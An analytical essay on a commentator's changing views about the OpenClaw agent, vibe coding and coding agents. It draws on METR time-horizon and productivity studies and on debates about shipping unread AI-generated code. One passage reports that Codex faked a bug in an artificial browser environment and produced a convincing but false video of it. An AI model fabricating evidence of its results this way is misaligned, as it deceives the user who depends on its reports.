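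### OpenClaw

Valdarrama's posts about OpenClaw show how quickly his public view of a product can shift. OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then MoltBot, is an agent that takes instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram and can act on users' files and accounts. On 26 January 2026 he wrote only "clawdbot is overhyped". On 31 January he called it "fun and powerful" and explained how to set it up within minutes on Emergent, an online platform. On 4 February he posted a video on installing it at DigitalOcean, which rents out servers, and called this "literally the fastest way". On 10 February he urged users to run a scanner from Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus, on their OpenClaw add-ons "before it's too late". He warned that such agents have access to people's files and data and "don't ask for permission".

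The archived text of these posts contains no payment disclosures, but it may be incomplete for the three longer ones. LunarCrush lists about 49,000 engagements for his post calling OpenClaw overhyped and about 235,000 for the DigitalOcean guide to installing it.

The posts don't strictly contradict each other, because a useful tool can still be overhyped. Valdarrama had already addressed security in the Emergent guide, where he recommended running the agent away from one's own computer to "keep things secure". A rented server also keeps the agent off the user's computer, which protects the files on a laptop but not the WhatsApp account that the user then connects.

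The scanner post, with its advice not to install any new add-on without scanning it first, still came six days after the most popular guide. Anyone who had followed that guide promptly could have been running unscanned add-ons for most of a week.

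## From demo to production system, and the change of view on coding agents

Valdarrama's story of the DeepSeek prototype that halted once its authors invited users has a simple explanation in queueing theory. Suppose that a server takes 2 seconds to answer a request and that requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue,

average response time = time to answer one request / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

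A team testing alone leaves the server almost idle and waits about 2 seconds. When users keep it busy half the time, the average wait rises to 4 seconds, and at 90% it reaches 20 seconds. Once requests arrive faster than the server can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Real LLM servers handle many requests at once, but each open conversation takes up memory on the chip, so they reach a similar limit when the memory runs out.

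The team in the story then tried another model, which Valdarrama treats as a mistake. By this formula, switching could work for a while. A smaller model that answered in 1 second would cut the load from 90% to 45% and the average wait from 20 seconds to less than 2. If the number of users then doubled, the wait would rise to 10 seconds.

### Why agents are harder to deploy

An agent has more chances to fail than a chatbot because it works through many steps on its own. In his post of 10 February 2026, Valdarrama called deploying agents ten times harder than deploying any other software he had built. Only three of his couple of dozen agents were in production, but a teacher builds many agents just to demonstrate something, so the causes he lists are more convincing evidence of the difficulty.

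He begins with long runs and unpredictable failures. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step demo works 95% of the time, and its author may never see it fail. A 50-step job works only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If the agent can retry each failed step once with the same odds, the 50-step job succeeds 99.5% of the time.

But he adds that agents must retry "intelligently", not blindly. Suppose an agent is halfway through paying 50 invoices when a payment request times out. If it starts again from the top, it pays the first 25 suppliers twice. Even repeating only the last payment is risky, because the bank may have received it. Unlike a demo in which every payment works, a production system needs to record every finished step, check whether the timed-out payment went through, and repeat it only if it didn't. It also needs to stop and alert a person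 if the bank rejects the password, since trying again won't help.

Retries also depend on noticing the failure, and agents can fail in ways that look like success. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before one change and failing after it. Luu repeated the test by hand and found that Codex had faked the bug in an artificial browser environment. A monitor that only detected crashes would have missed this. Luu still considered Codex a huge time saver, because its next answer was right.

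Valdarrama believes most companies are badly prepared to catch failures of any kind. On 31 January he wrote that they have no automated tests, no code review and no plan for undoing a bad release. His clients are probably worse prepared than average, since they needed a consultant.

Better models won't fix all of this. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, argues that the models have improved much faster than the software that connects them to a programmer's files and commands. One such program, OpenCode, split a feature of about 1,500 lines into ten subtasks and did them one at a time, although it could have done them in parallel. This caused a delay rather than errors, but a better model in the same program would have been delayed too.

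### Valdarrama on vibe coding

Valdarrama was scornful of amateurs programming with AI before the term "vibe coding" appeared in early 2025. The term means building software by describing it to a model and accepting the code without reading it closely. On 1 September 2024, he wrote that the people who said AI was all you need to write code were never developers, and compared them to someone who plays a racing game on an iPad and claims to be an F1 driver.

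On 9 March 2025 Valdarrama sided with the enthusiasts. An "indie hacker", or independent software developer, had spent a week making a game that earned $100,000 a month. Valdarrama mocked the game developers who were upset about it and wrote that "AI has changed the rules". Eight days later he posted that he was charging $1,000 an hour "to fix your vibe-coded mess".

The two posts are compatible, since a game can make money with messy code. The first is harder to reconcile with his post of 5 February 2026. In that post he called the stories of people building great applications overnight with AI, and making a lot of money from them, "all bullshit", although he had told one himself eleven months earlier.

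In August 2025 Valdarrama described meeting a man who couldn't tell Python from C++ and who challenged him to name something the man couldn't build with AI. In the full text on SuperX, Valdarrama admits that he "couldn't find the right words". On 26 November he named two examples, Salesforce and SAP, the large systems that companies use to manage their customers and accounts. He wrote that nobody could vibe-code these "or any other complex enterprise app". He was answering a user who thought people who understood software architecture could do it, so he was ruling it out for experts too.

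The next day he explained why. As a vibe-coded program grows, features that used to work stop working, the code becomes bloated, and the user keeps going back to the model without making progress. He called the ability to vibe-code "inversely proportional" to a program's complexity. That describes a gradual decline rather than a fixed limit, so better models could let people vibe-code larger programs.

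In early February 2026, about a week after agreeing with Karpathy that coding agents had crossed a threshold, Valdarrama described how his own work had changed. He used to tell a model exactly how to change a function, for example by replacing nested loops with a hash map (a structure for looking things up quickly). With the latest version of Claude Opus, he could just say that the function was too slow and should return the same results faster. This didn't always work, but it worked far more often than before.

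On 6 February he wrote that he used to spend 90% of his coding time writing code and 10% reviewing it, but now spent about 20% writing and 80% reviewing. That same week he joked about Claude Code doing things he had called impossible, and warned about unread AI-generated code, which he called "terrifying".

His argument against amateurs also changed. On 12 February he ridiculed the idea that "your mom" would build a grocery app with AI whenever she needed one. That argument is about what people will bother to do, and it is easier to defend than one about what they can do.

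Other experienced programmers have moved the same way. In August, Manrubia (2026) wrote in *Oh my craft!* about having written no code for months and opening the code editor only to read. Valdarrama had reportedly gone further by then and stopped reading AI-generated code. LunarCrush's archive ends in February, so it doesn't contain his reasons. He was doing what had terrified him six months earlier, unless he had found another way to check the code.

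These posts mix up three claims that each need different evidence: that novices can build complex systems, that experts can build them with agents, and that code can safely go unread.

### Can novices or experts build complex systems with AI?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. In its original method it then fits a curve of the form

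P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, and h is called its time horizon.

In January 2026, weeks after Valdarrama's posts about enterprise software, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Opus 4.5's successor reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that horizons had doubled every four months on the original plot, and that the update found some abilities were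 still growing exponentially.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human working times were systematically wrong, so a 12-hour horizon could be as short as about 5 hours or as long as about 28.

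Even 28 hours is tiny compared with the time needed to build a large business system. If 50 engineers would need two years to build one, that is about 200,000 working hours. Getting there from the 12 hours of early 2026 would take about 14 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, an agent would have an even chance of doing the whole job alone by late 2030. Valdarrama's limit therefore still looks right for someone who gives one instruction and waits, but that may change.

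That estimate may also be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are easier to define than most work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified. A two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, while someone who knew the project might be much faster. But nobody can fully specify a company's accounting system in advance, because part of the job is finding out what the company needs.

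Models are weaker at work that takes judgment. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

This matters most for novices, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, and a novice building a complex system has to supply both. The time horizons therefore give little support to the man who thought he could build anything. But they do count against Valdarrama's statement of 5 February that there was "absolutely no chance" of non-developers one-shotting anything of value. For example, a booking page for a hairdresser has value and is easy to describe and check.

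Experts are in a better position because they can divide a system into pieces that take a day each and test every piece. Willison (2026) describes an emulator that Amazon released to imitate its cloud services, so that programmers can test software without paying for the real ones. A swarm of agents wrote it, making 29,684 recorded changes in the first three weeks. The emulator is complex, but it was also unusually well suited to agents because its behavior could be checked against the real services.

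In *Joy and Curiosity 86*, Ball quotes antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, describing a more typical case. With AI, antirez took on complexity that would otherwise have been too much trouble, but still had to be "fully involved" throughout.

Mario Zechner, who helped build the core of OpenClaw, told the Wall Street Journal that start-ups can vibe-code new products quickly, but once those products reach a certain size, the start-ups have the same trouble as big companies, which have found agents of limited use on their existing software. Mims (2026), in *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming*, also quotes the computer scientist Timothy B. Lee, who points out that staff programmers know things about their company's systems that no model saw in training. Both arguments support Valdarrama's November 2025 description of vibe coding, but they don't rule out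 experts building complex systems with agents if they supply that knowledge and check the work.

### Does AI make experienced programmers faster?

METR has also tested productivity directly. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's first experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. AI tools from early 2025 made the work take 19% longer.

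METR began a second experiment that August with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that ten of the original programmers now finished 18% faster with AI (range 38% faster to 9% slower), and 47 new programmers finished 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people.

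The two experiments fit Valdarrama's change of mind fairly well. Early in 2025, when he was offering to clean up other people's messes, AI was slowing experts down in code they knew. By early 2026 it was probably speeding them up, although nobody had measured by how much. Both experiments mainly measured time, and faster work can still contain more mistakes.

### Can code safely go unread?

On 19 January 2026, Valdarrama cited a survey in which 68% of developers said they spent more time debugging AI code than writing new code. He concluded that AI assistants increase the amount of broken and insecure code that people ship. The survey doesn't show this, because a bug found while debugging may never reach a user. The comparison also becomes less informative as AI writes more of the code, because a developer who writes almost nothing by hand will spend more time debugging than writing even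 if the AI is excellent.

A better argument for his conclusion is that agents could make each feature more reliable and still leave users with more faults overall, because the team produces more code. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week containing 20 faults, and its checks catch 70% of them, so 6 reach users. With agents, it produces 5,000 lines a week with half as many faults per line, which makes 50 faults, and the same checks let 15 through. The checks may also get worse, since nobody can read five times as much code with the same care.

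The software blog Three Dots gives the example of a non-critical feature that had seemed simple but grew to 50,000 lines of generated code. The code appeared to work, and the author would have shipped it unread in a side project, but considered the risk of an outage too great to do so in a production system. Reading it was much harder than reading 50,000 lines written by a person.

In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport reports that a senior engineer who had been impressed by AI coding grew more doubtful after features generated with Claude Code crashed the company's product. Code written by people crashes products too, so this case can't show that AI code is worse. The Agentic AI Foundation's article *Dex Horthy* reports broader evidence from a benchmark called SlopCodeBench and from a failed experiment at Horthy's company, HumanLayer. In both, agents left to work unattended made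 codebases steadily harder to maintain. The article promoted a conference talk by Horthy, but the damage it describes is much like what Valdarrama described in November 2025.

The case for not reading every line of code is that doing so "has never been the most effective way" to validate a change, as Willison wrote on 22 August 2026. antirez argues that careful design and testing work far better than reading in many fields, such as the intricate code that runs models on graphics chips. But antirez had also spoken of checking all the AI-generated code that goes into Redis, where a mistake could affect a huge number of users.

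Whether reading code or testing it works better depends on the fault. In his February warning, Valdarrama mentioned duplicated logic and race conditions. When logic is duplicated, the same rule appears in several places, so a later change to one copy leaves the others wrong. Tests pass until then, but a reader may notice the copies. In a race condition, two parts of a program change the same data at once, and the result depends on which finishes first. A tired reader can easily miss this, and an ordinary test may pass many times before it fails, so the team needs tests that vary the timing.

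In *Joy and Curiosity 92*, Ball takes a middle position, checking samples of the code and reading closely only where a failure would do wide damage. The companies that sell coding agents are also cautious about important systems. An OpenAI manager told Mims that human engineers there remain responsible for reviewing AI-generated code in critical infrastructure, and Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code said that "the human still has the end responsibility".

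Valdarrama had already published rules that would make unread code less risky. On 3 February 2026 he advised users to have Claude Code describe its approach and wait for approval before writing anything, then list what could break and suggest tests. When fixing a bug, Claude Code should first write a test that reproduces it, then change the code until the test passes.

These rules leave one gap, because the same model writes both the code and the test. If the code makes an invoice due 30 days after the order instead of 30 days after delivery, the test can contain the same mistake and pass. Someone who knows when the invoices are due still has to read the test.
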